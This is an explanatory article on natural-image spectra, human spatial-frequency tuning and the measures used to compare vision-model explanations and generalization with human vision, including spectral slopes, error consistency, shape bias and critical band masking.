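# Using natural-image statistics to judge whether model explanations match human vision

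## Spatial frequency, natural images and model explanations

Spatial frequency describes how finely a pattern varies across an image. The outline of a hill against the sky has a low spatial frequency, while a cat's whiskers have a high one. Vision scientists have used the idea since the 1960s to describe what people can see, and since the 1980s to describe photographs of natural scenes, which have a characteristic mix of coarse and fine contrast.

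Machine-learning researchers have used both sets of measurements to judge vision models. Most of these models are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. The reasons for a network's decision are hard to read from its millions of internal numbers, so researchers compute explanations. The most common is a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the decision. Such a map may emphasize the scales that natural images contain and that people use. Several separate claims must hold before this shows that the model sees as people do and will cope with unfamiliar images as they do.

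### Waves, amplitude and phase

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of striped waves, each of the form

A cos(2π(ux + vy)/N + φ)

where N is the width of a square image in pixels, x and y give the position, and u and v count how many cycles of the wave fit across the picture horizontally and vertically. The wave's spatial frequency is f = √(u² + v²), and the ratio of u to v sets the tilt of the stripes. A is the amplitude, the strength of the stripes. The phase, φ, fixes where the bright stripes fall.

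The rewriting loses nothing. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, gives the example of a row of 18 pixels, which becomes the amplitudes of nine sine waves and nine cosine waves: 18 numbers either way. (A sine and a cosine of the same frequency add up to one wave with its own amplitude and phase.)

An image's amplitude spectrum records how much contrast it has at each frequency, while the phases determine how the waves at those frequencies line up to form edges and objects such as faces. Phase scrambling, which randomizes the phases and leaves the amplitudes alone, turns a photograph into something like television static, as the textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation* illustrates with a picture of an art gallery. *Amplitude swapping* combines the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another. The result generally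 looks like the picture that supplied the phases, although textures can reverse this, because their amplitude may be concentrated in a few frequencies. We can therefore learn a good deal about the scales in an image from its amplitude spectrum, but very little about what the image depicts.

### Units and octaves

Cycles per image is the number of times a pattern repeats across the picture. The finest pattern a pixel grid can show alternates from one pixel to the next, so an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for vision models, can show at most 112 cycles per image. Cycles per degree is the number of repeats within one degree of the viewer's visual angle, so it increases when the viewer steps back. It equals cycles per image divided by the picture's width in degrees.

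Converting cycles per image to cycles per degree requires a known viewing distance. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a chin rest to keep participants 107 cm from the screen, where a 224-pixel image spanned 3 degrees. At that size, 28 cycles per image is about 9 cycles per degree. If the same image filled 15 degrees, 28 cycles per image would be less than 2 cycles per degree. A model has no viewing distance, so comparing it with the human eye in cycles per degree requires assuming one.

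An octave is a doubling of frequency. The width of a band in octaves is log₂(f_high/f_low), so the bands from 2 to 4 and from 28 to 56 cycles per image are each one octave wide.

### The 1/f regularity and human tuning

Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece, choosing views without buildings or roads. In all six, amplitude fell roughly in proportion to 1/f as frequency rose, so power, which is amplitude squared, fell roughly as 1/f². On logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with slopes of about −1 and −2. Individual high-frequency waves are weaker, but the number of waves at frequency f grows in proportion to 2πf. The energy between f and 2f is the integral of (k/f²)(2πf), where k is a constant, which equals 2πk ln 2 for any f. Each octave therefore holds about the same energy. This would follow if scenes had the same statistics at every viewing distance, since stepping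 back only shifts the energy along the frequency axis. Field did not expect every scene to fit the pattern, and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. Later photographs gave similar but not identical slopes. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes Ruderman and Bialek's photographs of New Jersey woodland, in which power was proportional to 1/f^1.81. Ruderman traced the regularity to objects of many apparent sizes that partly hide one another.

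To measure human sensitivity to spatial frequency, Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, adjusted the contrast of striped patterns called gratings until they themselves could barely see them. The inverse of that threshold contrast, plotted against spatial frequency, is the contrast sensitivity function. With a grating 2 degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and dropped on both sides. The curve depends on viewing conditions, since a larger grating raised sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree and a dimmer screen moved the whole curve towards lower frequencies. Campbell and Robson also tested gratings with sharp-edged bars, which are the sum of a wave at the grating's basic frequency and weaker waves at three times that frequency, five times, and so on. They could tell such a grating from a smooth one only once the wave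 at triple the frequency had reached its own threshold. From this they concluded that the nervous system contains independent mechanisms, each sensitive to a limited range of frequencies.

Field connected the two findings. He found that a bandwidth between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves let the fewest units carry the most energy from his six photographs. This range fits the tuning of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. He presented this as a plausible link between vision and the natural environment, and said it was not a proof.

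"The frequencies human vision prefers" can mean the frequencies people detect most easily or the ones they need to recognize things, and a model might match one and not the other. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to photographs one frequency band at a time and found that people's recognition of objects depends on a band about one octave wide, at 28 to 56 cycles per image. That band would coincide with the peak of Campbell and Robson's curve only if the picture spanned roughly 7 to 14 degrees of visual angle. The 14 participants worked online, so viewing distance was not controlled as it would be in a laboratory.

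### Three things that stand in for an explanation

A saliency map explains one model decision about one image. It is often computed from the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with each pixel. Because the map has the same grid as the image, one can compute its spatial-frequency spectrum.

Synthesized images show what excites a unit inside the network, or an output such as "dog", rather than explaining a decision about a particular photograph. A researcher starts from noise and repeatedly alters the pixels so that the chosen unit responds more strongly. Without constraints, this procedure tends to produce fine, noisy patterns, so researchers commonly add penalties that favour smooth images. Some of the spatial-frequency content of the finished image therefore comes from the penalty.

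The third candidate is the model's internal representation, the pattern of activity that an image produces across the network's units. Strictly speaking, this is what needs explaining, but researchers use it as evidence of how a model processes images. It doesn't have to be laid out like a picture, so measuring which spatial scales it is most sensitive to takes an extra step, such as recording each unit's response to gratings.

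None of the three alone explains why a model generalizes to new images. Batterman and Woodward separate that question from explaining particular decisions. Saliency maps are meant to make such decisions intelligible to people, whereas networks may generalize because of statistical structure too complicated to translate into human categories. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had noted earlier, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), that many visualizations of networks prompt intuitions, but that most are qualitative and some later proved misleading.

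### The chain of inference

Put in order, the argument from spatial frequency to generalization runs like this:

1. Natural images have a known spectrum.
2. Human vision favours certain frequency bands.
3. A particular model relies on certain bands when it decides.
4. An explanation of that model shows certain bands.
5. Where the bands agree, the model will generalize as people do.

Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. The 1/f rule holds on average, so a set of test images with a lot of grass or printed text may not follow it.

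The spectrum of natural images also does not directly show which frequencies an observer uses. Natural images have roughly equal energy in every octave, yet people recognize objects using about one octave. A model that weighted all octaves as natural images do would therefore differ from a human observer, and so would a saliency map that reproduced the 1/f spectrum perfectly. A study that reports a match has to specify whether the model matched natural images or human vision.

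Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can look human without being faithful, and the two goals can conflict. Blurring a saliency map, for example, steepens its spectrum and can make it look more natural without changing the model. One of the test images of Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a standard network called ResNet-50 labels it "Indian elephant". A faithful map of that decision should highlight patches of skin. A map that traced the cat's outline would please a human viewer but misdescribe the model.

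The final step, from agreement to generalization, is the least secure. Two observers can use the same frequency band but pick out different features within it, just as a photograph and its phase-scrambled version have the same amplitude spectrum but differ in structure. Even if frequency use correlated reliably with good generalization across many models, changing a model's frequency use might not change how well it generalizes.

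### What it means to generalize as people do

The phrase "human-compatible generalization" covers three different achievements, and a model can manage one without the others.

The simplest measure is accuracy on shifted images, such as sketches, silhouettes or noisy photographs, which differ in kind from the images the model learned from. The model's percentage of correct answers is compared with that of people who saw the same images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) provides a widely used test, with 17 sets of such images and 85,120 responses from 90 people. Since people cannot memorize the thousand categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many models train, these tests usually ask for one of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle or truck, and convert the model's answers to match. Accuracy now distinguishes the best models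 from people rather poorly. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test with harsher distortions, the best models equalled or slightly surpassed people on mosaic-like and glitched images, and models typically did better than people when the distortion hid parts of the picture or changed its brightness.

A stricter standard is to make the same mistakes. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted from a measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa, starts from the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Call this o. Two good observers will agree often by luck alone. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement to expect by chance is

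e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and error consistency is

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e).

If two observers are each right 90% of the time, they should agree on 82% of images by chance (e = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they make errors on exactly the same images.

Two observers of unequal accuracy cannot reach an error consistency of 1. Geirhos and colleagues found average accuracies on silhouettes of 75% for people and 54% for models, and for a person and a model at those levels the maximum is about 0.56. A model that is never wrong scores 0 against any person who sometimes is, because their agreement equals what chance predicts. Accuracy and error consistency therefore conflict at high accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that the highest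 attainable consistency with people on the 2021 test is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 0.67. High consistency also doesn't prove that a model and a person use the same method, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists using different procedures.

The remaining standard is to ignore the changes that people ignore. Some of these changes are plain to see, like the elephant skin on the cat. Shape bias measures the response to them. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, discarded the answers that fitted neither, and took the share of shape answers among the rest:

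shape bias = shape answers/(shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. Because the score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, a model can have a high shape bias while failing to recognize most of the images. Subramanian and colleagues describe the score differently, as the share of all images that an observer sorts by shape, and use a human value of 0.99. There are also trivial ways to raise shape bias, so a high score alone is weak evidence of human-like vision.

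An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, that makes a model answer wrongly. Adversarial robustness is the percentage of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Subramanian and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using a method called projected gradient descent. Each step uses the model's gradients to change the pixels in a direction that favours a wrong answer, then trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. They set the limit at 0.1 per pixel and used at most 32 steps. Robustness scores depend on the limit and the strength of the search, so scores from different attacks are not comparable.

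## Measuring the spectrum of natural images

Before comparing a saliency map or a network's internal activity with natural images, a researcher needs a number for the images themselves. The usual one is the spectral slope. Most authors drop the minus sign and quote the exponent β in

power ∝ 1/f^β

so a larger slope means weaker fine detail relative to coarse structure. Getting from a photograph to β takes six steps, and a choice at any of them can shift the answer.

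### From photograph to slope

The first step is to choose the images. Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001), in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, drew 133 photographs at random from van Hateren's collection of about 4,000 calibrated outdoor scenes. Vision researchers have mostly used pictures of trees, shrubs and similar scenery, arguing that human vision evolved among them. The choice affects the measured spectrum, because sky has very different statistics from trees, and scenes with man-made objects have a slightly different slope. For a network trained on photographs of dogs and trucks, the training images may be a better reference than woodland.

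The second step reduces each pixel's three colour values to one brightness value. Reinhard and colleagues use luminance, while other researchers use 8-bit greyscale or a lightness scale designed to follow perceived brightness. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (Esteves and Makadia, 2026) instead keeps the three colour channels and averages their spectra. The exact brightness curve seems to matter little. When Reinhard and colleagues varied a test picture's gamma correction, which adapts an image to a particular display, the slope changed only slightly, and it changed most when the picture became very dark.

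The third step deals with the picture's borders. The Fourier transform treats an image as one tile in an endlessly repeating pattern. Where bright sky at the top of one tile meets dark ground at the bottom of the next, there is a sharp edge that the scene does not contain, and it adds energy at many frequencies. To suppress it, researchers multiply the picture by a window, a set of weights that fade to zero at the borders. The Hann window gives column x of an image N pixels wide the weight

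w(x) = ½[1 − cos(2πx/N)]

and treats the rows in the same way. Reinhard and colleagues use a circular window with a different curve, the Kaiser-Bessel window, on the central 512 × 512 pixels. They first compute a mean brightness with the same weights,

μ = Σ L(x, y)w(x, y) / Σ w(x, y)

where L is luminance, and then transform (L − μ)w/μ. Without the subtraction, the window would smear the picture's mean brightness into the lowest frequencies. The price of windowing is that the centre of the picture counts for much more than its margins.

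The fourth step is the Fourier transform F, which gives the power of each wave as

P(u, v) = |F(u, v)|²/N².

The fifth step averages over orientation. For each whole number k, one takes the mean power of all waves whose frequency rounds to k:

Ψ(k) = (1/N_k) Σ P(u, v), summed over waves with √(u² + v²) ≈ k

where N_k is the number of such waves. Some authors sum instead of averaging. Because N_k grows in proportion to k, a sum turns a power slope of 2 into a slope of 1, which a reader could easily mistake for an amplitude slope. The average also hides differences between directions. Natural scenes have more power in horizontal and vertical directions than in oblique ones, partly because of horizons and tree trunks.

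The height of the curve depends on image size. With the scaling above, doubling an image's width quadruples its power at a given number of cycles per image, so without rescaling, one can compare only the shapes of spectra from images of different sizes.

The last step fits the line

log Ψ(k) = c − β log k

by least squares, leaving out k = 0, the mean brightness. Here the range of the fit matters most. The lowest frequencies contain only a few waves and depend on the layout of a single scene. The highest suffer from noise, lens blur and aliasing, in which patterns too fine for the pixel grid reappear as coarser ones. Reinhard and colleagues therefore fit only the lowest 127 of their 256 frequencies. *GigaBench* (2026), a benchmark of ten extremely large images, fits from 2% to 80% of the highest frequency. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which measured ImageNet photographs, stops at 25%. In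 a 224-pixel image, that last range would run from about 2 to 28 cycles per image, and so would end just where the band that people use to recognize objects begins.

Half of the whole-number frequencies from 1 to 112 lie in the top octave, so a fit that weights them equally mostly describes fine detail. Averaging the points in bins of equal width on the logarithmic axis corrects this.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

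Shrinking a picture to half its width, after a blur to prevent aliasing, removes the top octave of spatial frequencies. Cropping to the central half turns a frequency of 40 cycles per image into 20. Neither changes the slope if the spectrum is an exact power law, but real spectra deviate from one, so both can change the slope. A crop may also remove the sky. Doubling the width of a small picture is worse, because it adds an almost empty octave at the top of the spectrum, which steepens any line fitted through it.

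Reinhard and colleagues ran one test of compression, on a computer-rendered room with a slope of 2.36. Converting the image to JPEG or GIF shifted the slope by less than 1%, although optional smoothing during conversion steepened it in proportion to the amount applied. Aliasing changed the slope more, from 2.36 with 64 brightness samples per pixel to 2.23 with one. The compression result comes from a fit to the lower half of the spectrum, so it may not hold at higher frequencies. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) found that variance in small image patches drops faster than a power law at the finest scales, and attributed this to lens blur, anti-aliasing, JPEG and the way cameras reconstruct colour from their sensors.

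Together, these choices can change which images appear to have steep spectra and which appear to have shallow ones. Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research*, ran three laboratories' methods on the same pictures. One method crops to a square and fits the amplitude spectrum after removing outlying frequencies. Another pads the picture with grey, resizes it to 1,024 pixels and fits power between 10 and 256 cycles per image. The third crops, resizes and drops the lowest and highest quarters of the frequencies. On 1,000 images from AVA, a dataset common in aesthetics research, the slopes from different methods correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86. Redies and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to prefer one method and put all three in their software. A published slope for natural images is therefore a poor standard for judging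 a saliency map, and the same code has to measure both the photographs and the maps.

### How much energy each octave holds

A slope becomes easier to picture as a division of energy between octaves. For any slope β, the integral for the energy between f and 2f, worked out earlier for Field's photographs, becomes

E(f, 2f) = ∫ (A/f^β)(2πf) df, taken from f to 2f

where A is a constant. Replacing f by 2f multiplies this integral by 2^(2 − β). With β = 2 the factor is 1 and the shares are equal. With β = 2.4 it is 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, so each octave holds about three quarters as much energy as the one below it. A flat spectrum, like that of independent random pixels, has β = 0, and each octave holds four times as much as the one below.

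For a 224-pixel image, the six octaves up to 112 cycles per image divide their energy as follows.

| Octave (cycles per image) | Power slope 2 | Power slope 2.4 | Flat spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 to 3.5 | 16.7% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 3.5 to 7 | 16.7% | 22.6% | 0.3% |
| 7 to 14 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 1.2% |
| 14 to 28 | 16.7% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| 28 to 56 | 16.7% | 9.9% | 18.8% |
| 56 to 112 | 16.7% | 7.5% | 75.0% |

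The flat column is the baseline for a noisy saliency map. If the map's pixels vary independently, three quarters of its energy lies in the top octave. The share rises to about 80% if we also count the diagonal waves above 112 cycles per image, which fill the corners of a square spectrum.

In the row for 28 to 56 cycles per image, the band that Subramanian and colleagues found people use, the share of energy is 16.7% for a 1/f² image and 18.8% for pure noise. Measuring the energy in that band alone would barely distinguish the two, so a comparison needs the whole distribution.

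### How much the slope varies

Reinhard and colleagues obtained a mean power slope of 1.88 (standard deviation 0.42) for their 133 outdoor photographs, close to the published value of 1.87 (standard deviation 0.43) for the full collection. The mean is stable, but individual images vary widely. In a photograph with a slope one standard deviation below the mean, each octave has 1.45 times the energy of the next coarser one. At one standard deviation above the mean, it has 0.81 times the energy. Van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, also found considerable variation in slope between images and between orientations within one image. Total contrast varied even more than slope.

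For natural scenes in general, Redies and colleagues report amplitude slopes of 0.8 to 1.5, with a peak at 1.2, which correspond to power slopes of 1.6 to 3.0, with a peak at 2.4. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001) reports a similar range of power slopes, 1.5 to 3, but a mean near 2. Methods disagree enough that this difference in the centre is unsurprising. Over the six octaves in the table, a power slope of 1.6 puts 30% of the energy in the top octave, and a slope of 3.0 puts less than 2% there. Even the 30% is far below the 75% for a flat spectrum.

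ImageNet-type photographs fall inside this range. *The Shape of Events* reports a power slope of 2.46 for ImageNet, with a nearly straight line over the fitted part of the spectrum. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) found 2.45 for 100,000 photographs from another collection, cropped and resized to 512 pixels. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026), using a cosine transform closely related to the Fourier transform, reports a slope of approximately 2 for ImageNet at 128 and 256 pixels and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled pictures. Its spectra departed from a straight line at the highest frequencies, but less so at higher resolution. Such collections have a power slope of roughly 2 to 2.5, and the exact value depends on the procedure.

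Individual ImageNet photographs also differ enough in their spectra to matter in practice. Esteves and Makadia trained an image generator that learns by removing noise from photographs. It produced better images when they set the noise according to each photograph's fitted line than when they used one median setting for all photographs.

Some images do not follow a straight line. In *GigaBench*, an image of the Andromeda galaxy has excess energy at middle and high frequencies, and the line explains only 74% of the variation in its spectrum. The spectrum of a kidney image drops sharply near the finest scales. *GigaBench* therefore also reports the share of energy above a quarter of the highest frequency. Redies and colleagues compute the mean squared distance of the points from the line. Either measure would help with saliency maps, which need not follow a power law.

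### Why the slope is near 2

The leading explanations start from the objects in a scene. Daniel Ruderman, whose account Batterman and Woodward set out in detail, imagined dropping cardboard shapes at random on the ground, each painted a single random grey and each covering part of what lies beneath. Two points a distance x apart have related brightness only if they lie on the same visible shape. Their average correlation is then

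C(x) = C₀ P_same(x)

where C₀ is a constant and P_same(x) is the probability that both points lie on one shape. If apparent sizes follow a power law, with no typical size, then so does P_same. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of C(x), so it follows a power law too. Apparent size depends on an object's real size and its distance from the viewer, which is how objects at all distances enter the explanation.

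Ruderman tested how robust the regularity is by turning every pixel in his photographs white if it was brighter than a threshold and black otherwise. The slope of the power spectrum changed only from 1.81 to 1.80. In an earlier test, he and William Bialek averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks, up to 32 by 32 pixels, which is like viewing the scene from further away. After rescaling, the distribution of contrasts had the same shape at every block size.

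Ruderman expected this robustness to hold only where neighbouring brightness values stay neighbours after recoding, and a random reassignment of values would destroy it. The slope also changes when a recording keeps edges but drops the surfaces between them. *The Shape of Events* compared ImageNet with a version made by showing each photograph on a monitor to an event camera, which registers only local changes in brightness. The power slope fell from 2.46 to 1.48. A saliency map that faithfully marked the edges of objects could therefore have a much shallower spectrum than the photograph it explains.

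Researchers disagree about how specific the mixture of object sizes must be to produce the spectrum of natural images. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* argues that many size distributions will do. A uniform patch has a flat spectrum at wavelengths much longer than the patch, and its power falls as 1/f³ at wavelengths much shorter. In a scene of many overlapping patches, the slope at each frequency is a weighted average of the patches' slopes, so values between 1.5 and 3 are to be expected. On this account, the spectrum's shape comes mostly from the sharp borders of objects, and a slope of exactly 2 has no special significance.

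Photographers' habits may also affect the spectrum. In *Statistics of lines of natural images and implications for visual detection*, Lee and Kardar measured the spectra of line segments extracted from photographs and found departures from scaling, which they attributed to photographers' tendency to frame pictures around whole objects. If they are right, pictures taken to show one object should be especially likely to depart from scaling.

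### What a matching slope leaves out

A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 brightness values. Its Fourier transform represents the same information with about equal numbers of amplitudes and phases. Discarding the phases leaves roughly 33,000 numbers, averaging over orientation leaves 128, and fitting a line leaves two, a slope and an intercept. A vast number of images share any given slope, and very few of them show anything recognizable. Ruderman (1994) similarly noted that natural images fill an infinitesimal part of the space of possible 256 × 256 images.

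A phase-scrambled photograph keeps the slope of the original. In the comparison by Redies and colleagues, the three methods for measuring the slope disagreed on photographs but agreed almost perfectly on 1,000 artificial random-phase images, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00. So the slope is easiest to measure on pictures that contain no objects. The slope is also a poor way to distinguish photographs from computer graphics. Reinhard and colleagues measured power slopes of 1.92 and 1.97 for two sets of rendered scenes, well within the scatter of their outdoor photographs.

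The power spectrum contains the same information as the correlations between pairs of pixels. Batterman and Woodward argue that these correlations can help to decide whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that telling a dog from a cat requires relations among larger groups of pixels. Photographs contain many such relations. In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek found that woodland scenes were highly non-Gaussian, so pairwise correlations do not fully describe their pixel values, and that local linear filtering could not make them Gaussian.

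Earlier experiments on human scene recognition had given conflicting results on whether people can use amplitudes without knowing where in the picture they occur. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, proposed that the answer depends on the category. Amplitudes without locations might help people tell natural scenes from man-made ones, but not a highway from a street.

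One inexpensive supplement to the slope is kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. For values x with a mean of zero it is

k = E[x⁴]/(E[x²])² − 3

where E denotes the average. It is zero for a bell curve and typically positive for natural images. Reinhard and colleagues, following work by Mitchell Thomson, recommend flattening the spectrum first, so that the result reflects phase structure alone. A phase-scrambled photograph should then score near zero, because a sum of many randomly placed waves has nearly bell-curve values, while the original should score well above it. Applied to a saliency map, the same test could distinguish concentrated, edge-like structure from noise with a natural-looking slope, though it would still not identify the object.

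## Measuring which spatial frequencies people use

A photograph's spectrum shows which spatial frequencies reach a viewer. To find out which ones the viewer uses, vision scientists record from single neurons, measure the faintest gratings that people can detect, or add noise to pictures until people can no longer recognize them. These methods measure different things and yield different frequencies.

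### Neurons in the visual cortex

For *Spatial frequency selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex*, De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) recorded from 358 cells in monkeys' striate cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They drifted gratings across each cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which it responds, and found the contrast that produced a fixed response at each spatial frequency. The cell's sensitivity is the inverse of that contrast. They measured its bandwidth between the two frequencies at which sensitivity fell to half its peak. A cell with a peak sensitivity of 50 at 7 cycles per degree, and a sensitivity of 25 at 5 and 10 cycles per degree, has a bandwidth of one octave.

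The median bandwidth was 1.4 octaves for simple cells, which respond to light and dark at particular positions, and 1.5 for complex cells, which respond to a pattern anywhere in the receptive field. Individual cells ranged from 0.6 to more than 2.5 octaves, and De Valois and colleagues warned against treating the cortex as having a single bandwidth. Preferred frequencies also ranged continuously from 0.5 to 15 cycles per degree among cells that serve the centre of gaze.

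Within that range, the number of cells preferring each frequency roughly followed the whole animal's contrast sensitivity at that frequency, while cells with different preferred frequencies were about equally sensitive. De Valois and colleagues inferred that the animal's sensitivity curve probably reflects how many cells serve each frequency. They applied the result to people because macaques and humans have very similar contrast sensitivity.

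Brain scans now better support applying findings from monkeys to people. Estimates of the preferred spatial frequencies in human V1 used to differ several-fold, but according to *Spatial Frequency Maps in Human Visual Cortex*, three reports now agree on how these frequencies change with distance from the centre of gaze. The scans also showed that bandwidth increases substantially from V1 to V2 and V3, so a bandwidth measured in one area can't be assumed to hold for the others.

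### The faintest visible grating

Contrast sensitivity describes the whole observer. Campbell and Robson measured a peak of 4 cycles per degree on one display, while *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) gives 2 to 4, and Parish and Sperling (1991) give 3 to 10.

The peak also depends on how long the pattern is visible. Legge (1978), in *Sustained and transient mechanisms in human vision*, showed two trained observers gratings from 0.375 to 12 cycles per degree for between 18 milliseconds and 3 seconds. Sensitivity stopped improving after about 100 milliseconds at 0.375 and 0.75 cycles per degree, but kept improving for about a second at 1.5 cycles per degree and above. Legge's fitted lines imply that lengthening the exposure from 100 milliseconds to one second raises sensitivity about 2.5-fold at 12 cycles per degree but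 by only 7% at 0.375. The peak of the curve therefore rises and moves to higher frequencies as exposure lengthens.

Researchers who need a formula for this effect often start from Kelly (1979), who varied the speed of the pattern and not its duration. He cancelled the effect of the observers' eye movements and then moved gratings across the retina at a constant velocity. At higher velocities the sensitivity curve kept its shape but shifted towards lower spatial frequencies. A grating of spatial frequency f_s that moves at velocity v flickers at each point with the temporal frequency

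f_t = v f_s

so Kelly's measurements also give sensitivity for each combination of spatial and temporal frequency. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* uses this to estimate sensitivity to a briefly shown image, which it treats as a pattern that switches on and off abruptly. The estimate agrees in direction with Legge's direct measurements, but it rests on a model of moving gratings.

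### Critical band masking

Detecting a grating only requires telling it apart from a blank screen, while recognizing an object requires assigning it to a category. Critical band masking can measure which spatial frequencies people use for either task. Harvey Fletcher introduced the idea in research on hearing, where noise hides a tone only if the two are close in pitch. Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied it to vision in *The visual filter mediating letter identification* and found that people identify letters with the same filter they use to detect gratings.

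Subramanian and colleagues adapted the method to photographs, in five steps.

1. They cropped ImageNet photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, turned them grey and reduced their contrast to 20%. Noise is hard to define for colour images, and low contrast leaves room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white.
2. They filtered random noise into seven bands, each one octave wide, with nominal centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. To each photograph they added noise from one band at a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, or no noise at all, which makes 29 conditions.
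3. Each participant sorted 1,100 pictures into 16 categories by clicking on buttons. The first 50 trials were practice with feedback. Pure guessing would be right about 6% of the time.
4. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the observer depends on that band.
5. They converted the thresholds into scores, from 4 for a threshold of 0.02 down to 1 for 0.16, with 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven scores.

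The curve is

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

where x numbers the bands from 0 to 6. Its three parameters give the three properties of the recognition channel:

centre = 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image

width = 2σ√(ln 4) octaves

peak sensitivity = 2^(A − 4)

The width is the distance between the points where the curve has half its full height.

At a given strength, the noise had the same total power in every band. A photograph with a power slope of 2 also has equal power in every octave, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about the same in each band, and differences between the thresholds mostly reflect the observer. With a slope of 2.4, the higher-frequency octaves contain less power, so noise there would interfere somewhat more for that reason alone.

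### How wide the human channel is

Subramanian and colleagues averaged the accuracies of their 14 participants and fitted one curve to the averages, with A = 4.00, μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42. The channel's centre is therefore 39.6 cycles per image, between the bands at 28 and 56, and its width is 1.00 octave. Neural networks had wider channels on the same test.

The width of 1.00 octave is less certain than its two decimals suggest. The fitted curve has a height of about 2 at the bands labelled 28 and 56, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.08, and is practically 0 at the other five bands. Its peak of 4 therefore falls between two tested bands, and its width equals the distance between them. A curve with a peak of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and stay below 0.1 at the other five. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each participant separately, the widths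 averaged 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54, while the centre hardly changed, at 39.1.

A range of 1 to 1.5 octaves is also easier to reconcile with earlier work. Subramanian and colleagues describe the object channel as the same one people use for letters and gratings, but they cite a width of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves for letters from Majaj and colleagues (2002). In *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002) cite Solomon and Pelli's estimate of about 2 octaves.

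The bands' positions are uncertain too. The study's supplement describes the top band as running from 112 to 224 cycles per image, but the finest diagonal wave that fits in a 224-pixel image has only about 158 cycles. If all the labels mark the lower edge of a band rather than its middle, the channel is centred half an octave higher, at 56 cycles per image.

The participants worked online with no time limit. Legge's results suggest that a short exposure would reduce sensitivity to higher frequencies, so the channel might be centred on a lower frequency in a laboratory test with brief flashes. Subramanian and colleagues discarded anyone who scored below 50% on pictures without noise. They considered 14 people enough because their thresholds differed very little.

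### Why filtering gives a different answer

Researchers can add noise to a band of spatial frequencies in a picture, or remove the band, and see whether recognition suffers. *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* describes both as standard approaches based on the same logic, that if a person does as well without some frequencies, the task does not require them. In practice the two methods give different results, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge.

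Published estimates of the best spatial frequencies for identifying letters mostly lie between 1 and 3 cycles per letter. But *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) reports that people still identify 80% of letters after a low-pass filter has removed everything above 0.9 cycles per letter. The filtered letter has only about a 2 × 2 grid of independent samples. If each sample could only be black or white, the grid could represent fewer than 16 patterns, too few for an alphabet of 26. Readers must therefore be using finer differences in brightness.

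Filtering a picture tests whether the remaining frequencies are sufficient. Masking leaves the useful frequencies outside the noisy band in the picture, so the observer's accuracy shows whether they can rely on those frequencies and ignore the noise. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, point out that every band of a letter contains diagnostic information and that people use the bands about equally efficiently, even though masking reveals a narrow channel. They found that the channel depends on scale, and they argue against fixed channels.

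Filtering can change the channel that masking measures. In *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, Young and Smithson (2014) masked letters that they had blurred with three kinds of optical error, including defocus. The change that blur made to the letters' spectrum did not predict how the channel shifted.

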